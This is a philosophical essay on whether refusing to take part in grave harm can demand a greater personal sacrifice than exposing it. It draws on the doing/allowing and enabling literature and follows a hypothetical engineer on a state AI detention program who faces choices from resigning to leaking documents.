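# Refusing to Take Part and Exposing Wrongdoing: How Much Each Duty Can Cost a Researcher

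## The choice between taking no part and speaking out

People who find out that their organisation is about to do serious harm can abstain, by declining a post, refusing a task or leaving. They can also expose the wrong to people who could judge it or stop it, whether inside the organisation, on an oversight body or among the public. Many hold that both can be duties, but that abstaining can require a greater sacrifice. Under this asymmetry, someone must accept a heavy loss, such as the loss of a career, rather than contribute to grave harm, but may keep quiet about harm that others do if speaking out would bring even a smaller loss.

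Philosophers' work on harm, rescue, whistleblowing and complicity bears on this choice. Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that others carry out, because one contributed to it. The choice matters in practice to the staff of national AI programs, meaning AI work that a state runs, pays for or directs for its security or power, including classified work at companies. These people may know of a wrong that outsiders cannot see, and may break the law by describing it.

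### What a duty can cost

A negative duty is a duty not to do something, such as a driver's duty not to run over a pedestrian, while a positive duty is a duty to do something, such as a passer-by's duty to call an ambulance for someone who collapses. The philosopher Philippa Foot connected this difference to negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid. She held that negative rights are in general stronger, so hurting someone takes more justification than withholding help from them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*).

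Obeying a negative duty can mean a serious loss even though it requires no action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes someone who can save their own life only by killing an innocent person. The duty not to kill requires them to accept death. In a more common case, a salesman who could close a deal only by lying has to let the deal go.

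A duty can also end when fulfilling it would require too great a loss. In Peter Singer's 1972 example, someone who passes a child drowning in a pond has a duty to wade in, even though it will dirty their clothes. If the child were in a flooded river where the rescuer would probably drown, most people think the duty would no longer bind and the rescuer could stay on the bank. The cost limit of a duty is the greatest loss it requires someone to accept.

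Samuel Scheffler, who defended a general permission of this kind in 1982, suggested that people may give their own good more weight than other people's, say up to ten times as much. At that ratio, a person must give up one unit of their own good to bring others eleven, but need not do so to bring them nine. Whatever the ratio, the cost limit on this model rises with the harm at stake, so comparing two cost limits requires holding the harm fixed.

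An excuse, by contrast, lessens or removes blame for an act that remains wrong. If a pharmacist prints the wrong dose on a bottle and a mother gives her son that dose, making him ill, she did the wrong thing judged by the facts, but nobody should blame her. The difference matters for someone who keeps working on a harmful project because she fears losing her income. If the threatened loss releases her from the duty to stop, she does no wrong by staying, but if it only excuses her, staying is still wrong and others should blame her less, or not at all.

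A supererogatory act is one that is good to do but not required, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. The Latin root means paying out more than is due. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the modern secular debate began with a 1958 article by J. O. Urmson, whose examples included a soldier throwing himself on a live grenade to save others. When someone is released from a duty, the act it required often becomes supererogatory, as with the man who jumps into the flooded river anyway.

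Employers demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, and some whistleblowers go to prison. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, therefore asks whether their reports go beyond the call of duty. Bellaby (2018), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, writes about secret state agencies and argues that intelligence staff who witness unjustified harm have a duty to reveal it, unless this would require too great a personal sacrifice. In that case, they still have a right to speak out but no duty to do so.

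### The engineer and her options

Suppose an engineer works on a classified AI program run by her government, where she trains a system that will select people for detention. She then sees test results showing that it will often select the wrong people. The program is going ahead regardless, and her managers have offered her a post on the team that will operate the system.

Stipulate that the harm is grave, since innocent people will lose their liberty, and that her evidence is good, so that she cannot put off the decision by doubting the facts. The case leaves open whether a replacement would do her work just as well, whether any colleague would speak up, and what the state would do to her. She has seven options, listed roughly by how far her knowledge travels:

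1. She declines the post on the operating team.
2. She refuses the task, staying in the program but doing no more training on this system.
3. She leaves quietly, giving a personal reason or none.
4. She leaves and says why without revealing secrets. Her public statement is that she expects the program to harm innocent people, and it contains no figures, names or documents.
5. She reports inside, taking the test results to her superiors or to the agency's own inspector.
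6. She reports to an authorised oversight body, such as a legislative committee whose members have clearance.
7. She gives documents to a journalist.

A researcher can abstain by declining the post, refusing the task or leaving quietly. She can expose wrongdoing by reporting it internally, to an oversight body or to a journalist. Giving a journalist secret documents is also an unauthorised disclosure, because the journalist is not cleared to receive them. Leaving and publicly saying why is partly abstaining and partly exposing, since she stops contributing and tells the public that something is wrong, though few people could judge whether she is right without the test results. Refusing a task can also include a small internal report, for example if she tells her manager that she will not train the system because it picks out the wrong people.

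A researcher can expose wrongdoing and still take part in it. The engineer could send the test results to the inspector and keep training the system, which would meet one duty while breaking the other. She could also resign and never mention the matter again.

Bernard Williams's 1973 story of George shows why abstaining in particular looks like a duty. George is a chemist with strong moral objections to chemical and biological weapons. Others urge him to take a job developing them, because otherwise it will go to a keener chemist who will get further with the work. Williams used the story against the view that people must always do whatever has the best results. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands points out that George presumably thinks taking the job would be wrong, not only that he is free to turn it down. He might well regard a public campaign against the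 laboratory as admirable but optional, and anyone who agrees with him on both counts accepts a version of the asymmetry.

The word "whistleblowing" fits the engineer's list badly. Definitions differ, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* gives five usual elements: an insider discloses non-public information, about illegal or immoral activity, outside the usual chain of command, in order to solve the problem. Tyler Shultz, an employee who told a state regulator about deception at the blood-testing company Theranos, meets all five. The engineer who takes her results to her own manager does not, because she stays within the chain of command, yet Boot counts internal reports as whistleblowing. Her resignation statement discloses no non-public information. "Exposing" covers every case in which she tells someone who could act, however whistleblowing is defined.

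Giving documents to a journalist raises a difficulty that the authorised routes mostly avoid. Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, reports a broad consensus that releasing state secrets to the public needs justifying. The most common reason is that the leaker takes over a decision about secrecy that, in a democracy, belongs to elected officials. Boot still thinks that some leaks are justified. For a full legal defence, the disclosure should serve the public interest, be a last resort and minimise harm. Bellaby likewise wants anyone who goes public to remove details that could endanger staff or operations. Nobody can have a duty to do something impermissible, so the question of how much the engineer must suffer to reach a journalist arises only if she may go to one.

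The safer options on the list are not always the more binding ones, however. Delmas (2014), in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, argues that citizens have a duty to report to the authorities only where the state is willing and able to hold wrongdoers to account. Where it is not, they have a duty to tell the public instead, even when doing so is risky or illegal. If the engineer's oversight committee answers to the minister who ordered the detentions, then on Delmas's view she may have a duty to take the most dangerous route.

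### Cost limits and actual costs

The asymmetry is the claim that a person can be required to sacrifice more to avoid taking part in a grave harm than to expose a harm of the same size. It concerns how much a person must be willing to give up, not how much either act would actually require in a particular place.

Refusing to take part and exposing wrongdoing are easy to confuse because avoiding doing harm is usually easier than preventing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing harm stresses that this is only a tendency. Throwing a life preserver to a drowning swimmer takes a moment, but someone whose brakes have failed may have to cling to a tree to stop their light vehicle from hitting a pedestrian.

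Refusal could likewise be the more dangerous act for the engineer. Imagine a state that treats refusal by staff of a classified program as sabotage, and that also runs an anonymous tip line, as many countries do for corruption. There she risks prison by refusing and almost nothing by reporting. For illustration only, set the cost limit on abstaining at five years in prison and the cost limit on exposing at one year. The same two limits then produce different verdicts in three imaginary states:

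| State | Price of refusing | Price of exposing | What she must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh on disclosure | Six months | Four years | Refuse; she may stay silent |
| Harsh on refusal | Eight years | Nothing | Expose; she may go on working |
| Equally harsh on both | Three years | Three years | Refuse; she may stay silent |

Only the state that punishes both acts equally isolates the asymmetry, because there the verdicts differ entirely as a result of the different limits on the two duties. In the state that punishes refusal harshly, the engineer must speak out but need not stop taking part. People usually expect the reverse from the asymmetry, but it still holds in this case.

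Some philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson and Helen Frowe, would reject the verdict for that state. They hold that a benefit to oneself can never make it right to kill when killing would otherwise be wrong, so the duty not to kill applies however much one would lose by keeping it. Anyone who extends that view to the engineer's work would say that she must refuse even if she loses eight years by it. The extension depends on whether training the system counts as doing the harm.

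### Three positions

The rescue position treats exposing wrongdoing as a positive duty. The engineer who speaks out is like the passer-by at the pond. She is preventing harm to others, so she is required to sacrifice less than she would be to avoid causing it. Richard DeGeorge, an early theorist of whistleblowing, takes this view. He holds that employees must weigh a report's likely success and its effects on themselves, and need not attempt one that will probably fail. The required sacrifice can still be large. DeGeorge thought it plausible that people must prevent great harm to many others "even at considerable expense to ourselves". Bellaby, who also starts from the duty to help people in danger, adds that when an intelligence agency does severe harm, only something like a threat to the whistleblower's life would lift the obligation. The rescue position therefore leaves open how much less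 a person must sacrifice to expose wrongdoing than to avoid taking part in it.

On the remedial position, exposing wrongdoing can be a more demanding duty for someone who has helped to cause the harm, because that person has a duty to stop it, warn of it or repair it. Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, criticizes the standard theory, arguing that the known facts about whistleblowing supply many exceptions to it. In his alternative, the point of speaking out is to avoid one's own complicity. An employee must reveal what she knows when she believes that her firm is doing serious wrong and that her work will contribute to it if she keeps silent. Boot (2019), in *Obligatory whistleblowing*, likewise writes of a "complicity-based obligation" on civil servants to disclose government wrongdoing.

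If the engineer's silence makes her a party to the detentions, her duty to expose them becomes more like the duty not to harm, and she should be expected to sacrifice more to fulfil it. Davis's account covers only current insiders, so she could apparently escape the duty by resigning. A remedial duty based on her past work would continue after she resigned, since the system she trained would still be selecting people to detain.

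According to the no-asymmetry position, the duty to refuse to take part and the duty to expose wrongdoing have the same cost limit. Shelly Kagan supplies part of the case by asking why a cost to oneself should weigh against a duty to help but not against a duty not to harm. However, costs might weigh against both duties in the same way while the duty not to harm remains the stronger of the two. Losing one's legs would then be reason enough not to save a life but not enough to justify taking one. Defenders of the position therefore also have to deny that the duty not to harm is stronger, as James Rachels did in 1975 when he argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

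The position has a strict and a lenient form. The strict form raises the limit on how much exposing wrongdoing can require to the limit for abstaining, so the engineer must accept any loss to speak out that she would have to accept to stop work. The lenient form lowers the limit for abstaining instead, so she may go on training the system if stopping would bring a loss large enough to let her keep silent.

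## How much a person must give up to avoid doing harm, and to prevent it

The engineer's duties to stop work and to speak out differ in how much she must give up only if it matters morally whether a person does a harm or merely lets it happen. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that it does matter, because doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. For someone weighing her career against a wrong, the doctrine is easiest to understand as a claim about how much she must give up. To avoid some losses, she may allow a harm that she would not be permitted to do.

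Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, use the example of a broken arm, expanded slightly here. A machine is about to break your arm, and you can escape only by pushing a stranger into it, which will break his arm instead. Most people think you may not push him. Now suppose the machine is about to break the stranger's arm, and you can save him only by putting your own arm in the way. It seems much more acceptable to let his arm break. In both cases either your arm or his will break, so the size of the loss cannot explain the difference. Barry and colleagues present these judgments as common opinion and did not test them. Their experiments concern how people classify harms and who should pay compensation afterwards.

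Fiona Woollard, who has defended the doctrine at book length, asked in an interview with Richard Marshall, *On doing and allowing harm*, whether a person may refuse to save someone if they would die doing it, even though they may not kill someone to save their own life. In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) answers yes with the story of Bob, who will die of a snake bite unless he reaches a hospital soon. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it with his car, but then he would not get to the hospital in time. Most people think he may drive on. In the other version, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Most people think he must not push it, even though he will die if he doesn't.

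### Two cost limits

Let *h* be the size of a harm to other people and *c* the loss to the person who has to choose. Call the greatest loss she must accept to prevent the harm *R*(*h*), for rescue, and the greatest loss she must accept rather than do it *D*(*h*). According to the doctrine, for any serious harm,

*R*(*h*) < *D*(*h*).

When *c* is no greater than *R*(*h*), she must neither do the harm nor let it happen. When *c* lies between the two limits, she may let it happen but may not do it. She may do it only when *c* exceeds *D*(*h*). If common opinion about Bob is right, the loss of his own life lies between the two limits for Victor's death.

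The inequality also shows what is wrong with a famous argument against the doctrine. Rachels described two men who would each inherit a fortune if a young cousin died. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones arrives planning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. But Jones would lose only the chance of an inheritance by pulling the boy out, and that loss is below both limits, so both men would be acting wrongly whether or not the limits differ. A test of the doctrine needs a loss that might lie between the limits, as in Bob's case.

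According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing harm, Warren Quinn, who defended the doctrine in 1989, took it to be about how much justification an act needs, not how bad the act is when it is unjustified. The police need less justification than a neighbour does to enter your home, yet an unjustified police raid is, if anything, worse than an unjustified break-in by a neighbour. In the same way, letting someone die without justification could be as bad as killing someone without justification, even though killing is harder to justify.

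Anyone who rejects the inequality has to say where the two limits meet. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard 2024) argues that without the doctrine morality would be either far more permissive or far more demanding than people suppose. Bob could crush Victor to save himself if the accepted limit on rescue also applied to doing harm. If the accepted limit on doing harm also applied to rescue, he would have to die to stop a boulder he had nothing to do with. Consequentialism, the view that an act is right only if it has the best results overall, sets both limits at the size of the harm. A person would have to accept any loss smaller than the harm she could prevent, and she could do any harm smaller than the loss she would avoid by doing it.

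### What happens as the harm grows

Thomas Hurka, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands, uses invented numbers to derive both limits. Suppose a person may count her own life as heavily as ten strangers' lives, and suppose that intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong unless it saves at least a hundred others. She may then let up to ten strangers die to save herself, but she may not kill even one, because her life counts as only ten of the hundred required. Her own stake still makes some difference, since she could kill one person to save ninety if she were among the ninety. The ninety lives plus the extra ten for her own add up to a hundred.

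We can apply these numbers to the engineer, again only as an illustration. Suppose she may give a year of her own liberty as much weight as ten years of other people's, and that taking a year of someone's liberty is a hundred times as hard to justify as failing to prevent its loss. Then *R*(*h*) is a tenth of the harm, and *D*(*h*) is ten times the harm.

| Wrongful detention at stake | Most she must serve to prevent it | Most she must serve rather than do it |
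|---|---|---|
| One person for a year | About five weeks | Ten years |
| Ten people for a year each | One year | The rest of her life |
| A thousand people for a year each | The rest of her life | The rest of her life |

Both limits rise with the harm, but nobody can lose more than everything she has. In the last row, a tenth of the harm is a hundred years, so the limit on rescue and the limit on doing harm have both reached that maximum. This is awkward for anyone who wants to apply the asymmetry to the worst things a state could do with AI. With fixed weights, the asymmetry is clear for moderate harms but disappears for enormous ones, where the engineer would have to speak out whatever she stood to lose. To defend the asymmetry in those cases, one needs a reason why the limit on rescue grows more slowly than the harm or stops growing.

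Hurka describes two ways to limit what a person must give up to help others. The extra weight she may give her own good could increase with the size of her loss. She might have to put up with a headache if others would gain more than five times as much, but have to give up her legs or her life only if they would gain more than twenty or thirty times as much. If the figure for a life were thirty, she would still have to die to save thirty-one people, so what she must give up would still rise with the benefit to others, only more slowly. Alternatively, there could be a ceiling, so that she would never have to accept some losses, however many people would benefit. Hurka's example is being tortured to death.

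An increasing weight also helps with a problem Helen Frowe has raised, that no single ratio seems to give the right answer in every case. At ten to one, a person would have to die to save eleven strangers, which many people think is too much. At a hundred to one, she would not have to die to save them, but she also would not have to lose a finger to save ninety-nine other people from losing one each.

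If there were a limit on how much someone must give up over her whole life, a person who had reached it could refuse to spend a dollar to save a drowning child. Because that result is odd, Hurka also considers a view on which past sacrifices make it harder to require further large ones but never excuse someone from a tiny one. On that view, an engineer who had already lost a job by reporting wrongdoing could refuse a loss that a colleague who had never risked anything would have to accept.

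### Costly rescue in an emergency

Asked about Singer's child in the pond, Woollard told Marshall that a passer-by must wade in even if it ruins an expensive suit, makes him miss a meeting worth £10,000, or will almost certainly leave him with broken legs. But she does not think he must give up his life, or accept permanent injuries that would severely incapacitate him, except perhaps in truly exceptional circumstances.

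She also distinguishes between losses that are a side effect of helping and losses that are the means of helping. A person has a duty to wade in and save a child even if he will break his legs on the rocks. She is inclined to think he would have no such duty if he could save the child only by first breaking his own legs. Part of her reason is that letting others use your body for something harmless in itself takes away less of your authority over it, even if that use later leads to a heavy loss. Retaliation against a whistleblower is a side effect in this sense, because speaking out does not itself harm the speaker.

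According to Woollard, this demanding duty applies only to someone who is personally involved in an emergency, by being physically close, being the only one who can help, or having met the victim. The engineer might qualify as the only one who can help, because outsiders cannot see the test results, though this is less plausible if her colleagues have seen them too. Theron Pummer and Roger Crisp object in *Rescue and personal involvement* that the cases Woollard uses to support these conditions contain confounding factors. If so, the cases do not establish that personal involvement raises the limit on what a person must give up. There would then be less reason to think that the engineer owes more than a stranger with the same information, though rescues that demand great sacrifice might still be required.

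### The argument for the asymmetry

The doctrine concerns doing and allowing harm in general. To get from there to the claim that abstaining can require more of a person than exposing, one needs four premises:

1. A person may give her own good extra weight, so there is a limit to what she must lose to prevent harm.
2. That extra weight justifies much less, or nothing at all, when she would be doing the harm herself.
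3. Working on the project counts as doing harm, or as something close to it, such as enabling others to do it.
4. Keeping quiet about the project counts only as allowing harm.

Premises 1 and 2 are general claims about morality, while premises 3 and 4 depend on what the project is and what the person has already contributed to it. For example, a person who set the harm in motion may be in a different position from a bystander.

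Scheffler argues for premise 1 from human psychology. People can rank outcomes impartially, by how much good they contain, but they also have a personal point of view from which their own projects matter more because they are theirs. Scheffler thought an adequate morality should reflect both. Others have argued that people need the permission in order to have real freedom of choice, or to count as ends in themselves and not just as means to the general good. Kagan doubted whether any argument of this sort does more than restate, in grander words, the conviction that such permissions exist.

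He also pointed out that the permission is dangerous on its own. If a person may save her own life instead of two strangers', and killing is no worse than letting die, then she may also kill two strangers to save herself. Not even consequentialism allows that, since two deaths are worse than one. Premise 1 without premise 2 therefore leads to the lenient form of the no-asymmetry position, on which the engineer may go on building the system whenever she is permitted to keep quiet about it.

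Quinn's argument for premise 2 starts from what it means for your body to be yours. Suppose others were allowed to injure you, even to cut off your finger, whenever they would gain more than you would lose. The balance of gains and losses would then decide what happened to your body, whatever you wished, and your body would "belong to the human community", as Quinn put it, and not to you. So there must be a right against interference that can hold even when other people's needs are greater. Quinn thought it incoherent to make rights to aid stronger than rights against interference, and if the two were equally strong, others could again cut off your finger for a greater gain. He concluded that rights against interference are stronger, so doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it.

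Frances Howard-Snyder pointed out that Quinn showed why some rights must be able to hold even when other people's needs are greater, but not why these should be rights against interference. His argument would work just as well for rights that protected the top half of the body more than the bottom half. Without a reason to draw the line between doing and allowing, it gives the engineer no reason to treat taking part and keeping quiet differently.

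Woollard tries to fill the gap by arguing that other people can intrude on what is yours in two ways. They can damage it by what they do, as when a driver hits a pedestrian, which she calls causal imposition. Or their needs can place demands on it, as when the driver has a duty to wreck his car against a falling tree to shield the pedestrian, which she calls normative imposition. She argues that for something to belong to you, you need protection against both. Other people must not be free to break it whenever that would be for the best, and you must not have to hand it over whenever they need it more. The doctrine protects you against damage through a strong duty on others not to do harm, and against demands through a permission to allow harm when preventing it would require a large sacrifice.

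Someone could reply that people might have a different relation to their bodies, one that protected them equally against the harm others do and the harm others allow. Woollard answers that if other people were not permitted to let your body come to harm, they would have to use their own bodies to keep yours safe, and their bodies would then not be at their own disposal.

She concludes that if anything genuinely belongs to anyone, some version of the doctrine is true, and she thinks a person's own body obviously belongs to them. The protection is not absolute, since your car is still yours even if you must use it to take someone with a heart attack to hospital and the trip damages it. The argument therefore supports a gap between the two limits without fixing its size. It also gives bodies more protection than other belongings. In the engineer's case, the people who would be locked up have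 stronger protection than her salary. That strengthens the case for making her give up her job rather than take part, and weakens the case for letting her keep quiet to save it. If speaking out would put her in prison, her own claim to be left alone becomes much stronger.

Woollard's account relies on a definition under which a person does harm when a fact about her behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm, not merely a background condition. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her book, objects that this definition seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm. The objection bears on premise 3 more than premise 2, since one can accept that people need both kinds of protection while disputing which acts count as intrusions.

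In 2004 Scheffler gave a different argument for distinguishing between doing harm and failing to prevent it, one that does not depend on ownership. To hold yourself to any moral requirement, he argued, you have to see yourself as in charge of your own conduct. Regulating your conduct is itself something you do, so you already treat what you do as your special responsibility. This explains why people feel answerable for their own acts first. But Scheffler argued only for some distinction of roughly this type, and did not show that a person must lose her career to stay on the right side of it.

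### Singer and the cost of helping

Singer challenges the asymmetry by arguing that people must give up far more to prevent harm than they think. He argues that if you must ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a pond, you must also give up a similar amount of money to save a child far away, since distance makes no moral difference. The same argument then applies to each further £50 you could give.

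Hurka notes that Singer's pond case cannot establish the duty he prefers, which is to keep giving as long as others would gain more than you would lose. For that, Singer would need a starting case in which people agree that you must lose both legs to save one child, or die to save two, and people do not agree on that. His argument could therefore considerably raise the limit on how much a person must give up to rescue others, without raising it as high as the limit for avoiding harm.

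Others deny that saving a child from a pond is like saving a distant one. Suppose you see a child drowning while you are hurrying to make an urgent donation that will save two lives. If there were only one general duty to do good, you should leave the child and make the donation. Many people think that would be wrong, which suggests that emergency rescue is a separate and stronger duty. Woollard adds that people can own their lives and still have to make great sacrifices, as long as such demands are rare. She still thinks that most people in rich countries should give much more to the distant poor than they do, because regular, moderate contributions leave people in control of most of their resources.

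If Singer is right, the engineer may have to accept a considerably greater loss to expose the detentions than people are usually expected to bear. This only partly supports the strict form of the no-asymmetry position, unless one also accepts that she may do the harm herself whenever her own loss would be greater than the harm.

### Whether "too demanding" is an argument

The most natural defence of a low limit on how much a researcher must give up to expose wrongdoing is that a higher limit would demand too much. Philosophers have mostly raised this demandingness objection against consequentialism. Tanyi (2015), in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, divides it into the claims that consequentialism is excessively demanding and that no adequate morality can be.

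Sobel argues in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* that the complaint that a duty asks too much depends on a further moral assumption. Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Many people think a duty to give her a kidney would ask too much of Joe, who could live a decent but reduced life with the other. But Sally could complain that a morality that lets Joe refuse asks her to die, which is a bigger loss than his. Anyone who sides with Joe must already believe that a loss counts for more when morality requires someone to bear it than when morality merely allows it to happen to them. The complaint therefore presupposes something like the doctrine of doing and allowing, so it cannot also be a reason to accept that doctrine.

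Sobel considers several ways to rescue the objection that consequentialism demands too much. Victims of famine and illness get no time off, so it doesn't help to object that consequentialism gives people none. Nor does it help to compare totals over a lifetime. Refraining from harm usually takes little and preventing all the harm one could is ruinous, but people who go without help also bear losses over a lifetime. Sobel suggests that complaining only about what one must give is like rejecting a tax system because the taxes are high while ignoring what they pay for.

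Hurka replies that complaints about a duty's demands do not always depend on the distinction between doing and allowing. A duty not to kill even to save your own life is extremely demanding, and some people think it is sometimes too demanding, yet it requires you to allow your death, not cause it. In his view, all that matters is that the duty applies to you, so the relevant losses are your own. He adds that this complaint differs from the one that consequentialism permits too much. W. D. Ross's theory, for example, forbids killing and lying for a slightly better result but otherwise requires people to do as much good as they can, so it avoids the charge of permitting too much but can still be accused of demanding too much.

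Hurka is right that a duty can be demanding without making people harm themselves, but his reply is weaker against the version of Sobel's argument that uses Joe and Sally. That version distinguishes losses that morality requires from losses that it permits, and Hurka's definition of demandingness relies on the same distinction. Sobel anticipates this reply, arguing that we can decide to use the word "demand" only for what morality requires, but that this does not show that Joe's kidney matters more than Sally's life. In *Dimensions of Demandingness*, Woollard responds to Sobel, Kagan and Liam Murphy, who had made a similar criticism. She accepts that people treat different kinds of loss differently when they call a duty too demanding, and argues that these differences can be explained, though not all in the same way.

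Given this dispute, anyone who thinks the engineer may keep quiet cannot rely only on the years she could spend in prison, because the people wrongly detained could point to their own years. A defender of her silence also needs an independent reason why she may put her own years first. On Woollard's account of ownership, the reason is that a duty to speak would put her life at the disposal of others in a way that a duty not to lock them up does not.

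### Accepting death rather than killing

Duties not to harm usually require little sacrifice, because most of what a person could do at any moment harms nobody. They become demanding when something she wants or needs depends on the harm. Bob must accept death because the boulder blocks his only road to the hospital and he cannot move it without crushing Victor. The engineer would normally lose nothing by not locking up innocent people. She faces a heavy loss only because her livelihood depends on a program that will lock them up. Hurka uses numbers to explain how the duty can remain binding despite such a loss. If the duty not to kill has a weight of a hundred and a person's own life has a weight of only ten, even losing her life falls far short of outweighing the duty.

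Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own loss should count against duties not to harm or otherwise wrong others. If it counts in the same way against every duty, the amount a person must give up to avoid doing harm is very high but finite, and their own loss may sometimes be enough to justify a smaller wrong, such as lying. Frowe and Thomson deny that it counts against these duties, so they face Kagan's question of why it should count against a duty to rescue.

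Woollard's distinction suggests an answer. The duty to rescue is limited because a person is protected against having her life put to other people's use. A duty not to harm does not, as such, put her life to any particular use, so this protection does not limit it. The answer is less convincing when avoiding harm takes considerable effort, as with the man who must cling to a tree to stop his runaway vehicle. It also has to allow for small harms, since most people think someone may shove past a stranger and bruise him to escape a fire.

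A further objection is that a duty to accept great losses to avoid doing harm would make ordinary life impossible. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that almost anything a person does will unforeseeably lead to harm in the distant future. Such a duty therefore seems to require her to do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act raises someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. Driving to work does not plausibly raise any particular future person's risk. The engineer cannot use this defence, because her test results show that the system will select innocent people.

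Jonathan Quong and Frances Kamm take a position between Frowe's and the view that a person's losses always count, holding that losses to oneself can weigh against some duties not to harm. Many people think that if someone throws an innocent man off a cliff and he is about to crush you, you may destroy him with a ray gun to save your life. Some also think you may turn a runaway trolley away from yourself onto a track where it will kill a bystander. But Quong and Kamm deny that you may throw the bystander in front of the trolley, because you would be using his death to save yourself.

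The engineer foresees that innocent people will be detained by mistake, but she does not need them to be detained in order to keep her job. On Quong and Kamm's view, her own loss might therefore have some weight against the harm she would do. However, they defend this view mainly for cases in which a person's own life is in danger, and she may be risking only her career. Kagan's question also applies to them, since they have to explain why a person's own loss should count when she foresees a death but not when she uses the death as a means.

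## What counts as contributing to harm in a large project

The engineer trains a system that officials use to choose whom to arrest, and the police make the arrests. The argument for the asymmetry depended on the premise that working on such a project counts as doing harm, or something close to it. That may not be true of someone who only supplies the means for other people to do harm. If training the system were only a way of letting the detentions happen, any loss that allowed her to keep quiet would also allow her to keep working.

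### Carts on a hill

Philosophers test their ideas about such conduct on cart stories that go back to Jonathan Bennett. In Push, Sue pushes a cart at the top of a hill, and it rolls down and injures Bill. In Stay Back, the cart is already rolling, and Sue could put a rock in its way but does not. In Remove, the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and Sue takes the rock away.

Philosophers generally agree that Sue does harm in Push and only allows it in Stay Back, but they disagree about Remove. As Barry and colleagues read them, Bennett and Quinn would say that Sue does harm there, because she moves or acts. Foot would say that she allows it, because the harmful sequence was already under way and Sue let it continue.

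In a 2016 book on global poverty, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put Remove in a category of its own, enabling harm. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019) sets out the two tests they use. The test of relevant action is met if Sue was relevant to the injury because of something she did. The test of a complete causal process is met if an unbroken sequence runs from her action to the injury, which in simple cases means that energy passes from her to the victim. Push meets both tests and Stay Back meets neither. Remove meets only the first, because Sue acts but no such process runs from her through the cart to Bill.

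Taking away a rock does not always count as enabling harm. If the rock is holding a cart in place at the top of the hill and Sue pulls it out, Barry and Øverland say that she does harm, because she releases the energy stored in the cart.

Their three categories form a scale. A person must bear most to avoid doing harm, less to avoid enabling it and least to prevent it. If *E*(*h*) is the greatest loss she must accept rather than enable a harm of size *h*, then

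*R*(*h*) < *E*(*h*) < *D*(*h*).

Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, explains why enabling ranks above allowing. A person "gives rise to cost" when someone else would have escaped a loss if she had not been there. Bill would have been fine in both Push and Remove if Sue had stayed at home, but in Stay Back the cart would have hit him anyway. In Barry and Øverland's view, doing ranks above enabling because people who do harm have more control over whether they give rise to cost.

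Two of their judgments suggest that people must bear a much greater cost to avoid enabling a death than to prevent one. They think a man need not divert an avalanche from a child onto the new house in which he has invested most of his savings, if he knows nobody will compensate him. But they call it plainly impermissible to remove a rock to save your own limb from a runaway cart if doing so lets a different cart kill an innocent person. Woollard does not find the verdict about the limb plain. If she is right to doubt it, *E*(*h*) may be a good deal closer to *R*(*h*) than these judgments suggest.

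Barry and colleagues add that enabling harm is more like allowing it when a person shifts a loss from some strangers to others, but harder to justify than allowing it when she shifts her own loss onto someone else. The engineer who keeps training the system to save her career is shifting her own loss, so her enabling looks harder to justify than allowing the harm would be.

Barry's example of enabling is close to the engineer's case. A rich country sells arms to a dictatorial regime, which uses them to terrorise its population. He says the seller contributes to the harm rather than merely failing to prevent it, and that knowingly providing others with the means of harm is "a particularly problematic way of contributing". The arms seller gives a wrongdoer a new ability, whereas a person who removes a rock takes away one protection against a danger that already exists. On this view, the engineer's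 cost limit should be high for an enabler, though still below that of the officials who order the arrests.

### Woollard's objections

Woollard praises the account but thinks both tests need more work. The relevant action test depends on picking out the right fact about what someone did. When she is late to collect her children, her husband asks whether she was struggling with a broken-down car or playing with a puppy. Both are actions, but the relevant fact is that she did not collect them. Barry and Øverland avoid the simplest form of this problem by asking how the agent was relevant to the harm, but they do not explain how to find the relevant fact. Suppose a system goes into use unless a reviewer objects within ten days, and she lets the deadline pass. It is unclear whether she has contributed by reviewing it or has only failed to object.

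Woollard's objection to the causal test matters more for AI programs. A registrar who pronounces a couple married, someone who sends money by internet banking and a parliament that enacts a law can all be part of an unbroken sequence, although the energy that passes between the people involved does not explain the result. Barry and Øverland say they are not trying to cover such cases, but an arrest order is one, and so is a risk score that leads an official to sign it. Woollard would replace the complete causal process with an "intact sequence", which need not be physical.

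She also thinks that removing a barrier can count as doing harm, not just enabling it. In another version of her story about Bob and Victor, a parked car stands in the boulder's path and will stop it. If the car is Victor's and Bob drives it away, Woollard says Bob does harm, because Victor had a claim on the car protecting him. If the car is Bob's own, he enables harm, which she treats as a kind of allowing, though not morally equivalent to doing nothing. She thinks Bob may drive to hospital in his own car to save his own life, but not in Victor's.

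Barry replies that Bob enables harm in both versions. The version in which Victor owns the car is worse because Bob also violates Victor's property rights, and because leaving the car where it is would be a greater loss to Bob if he owned it. Barry wants a distinction that people can draw before making any moral judgments, since its purpose is to help them make those judgments. He seems right about the method, but the practical difference is small, because both he and Woollard require more of Bob when the car is Victor's.

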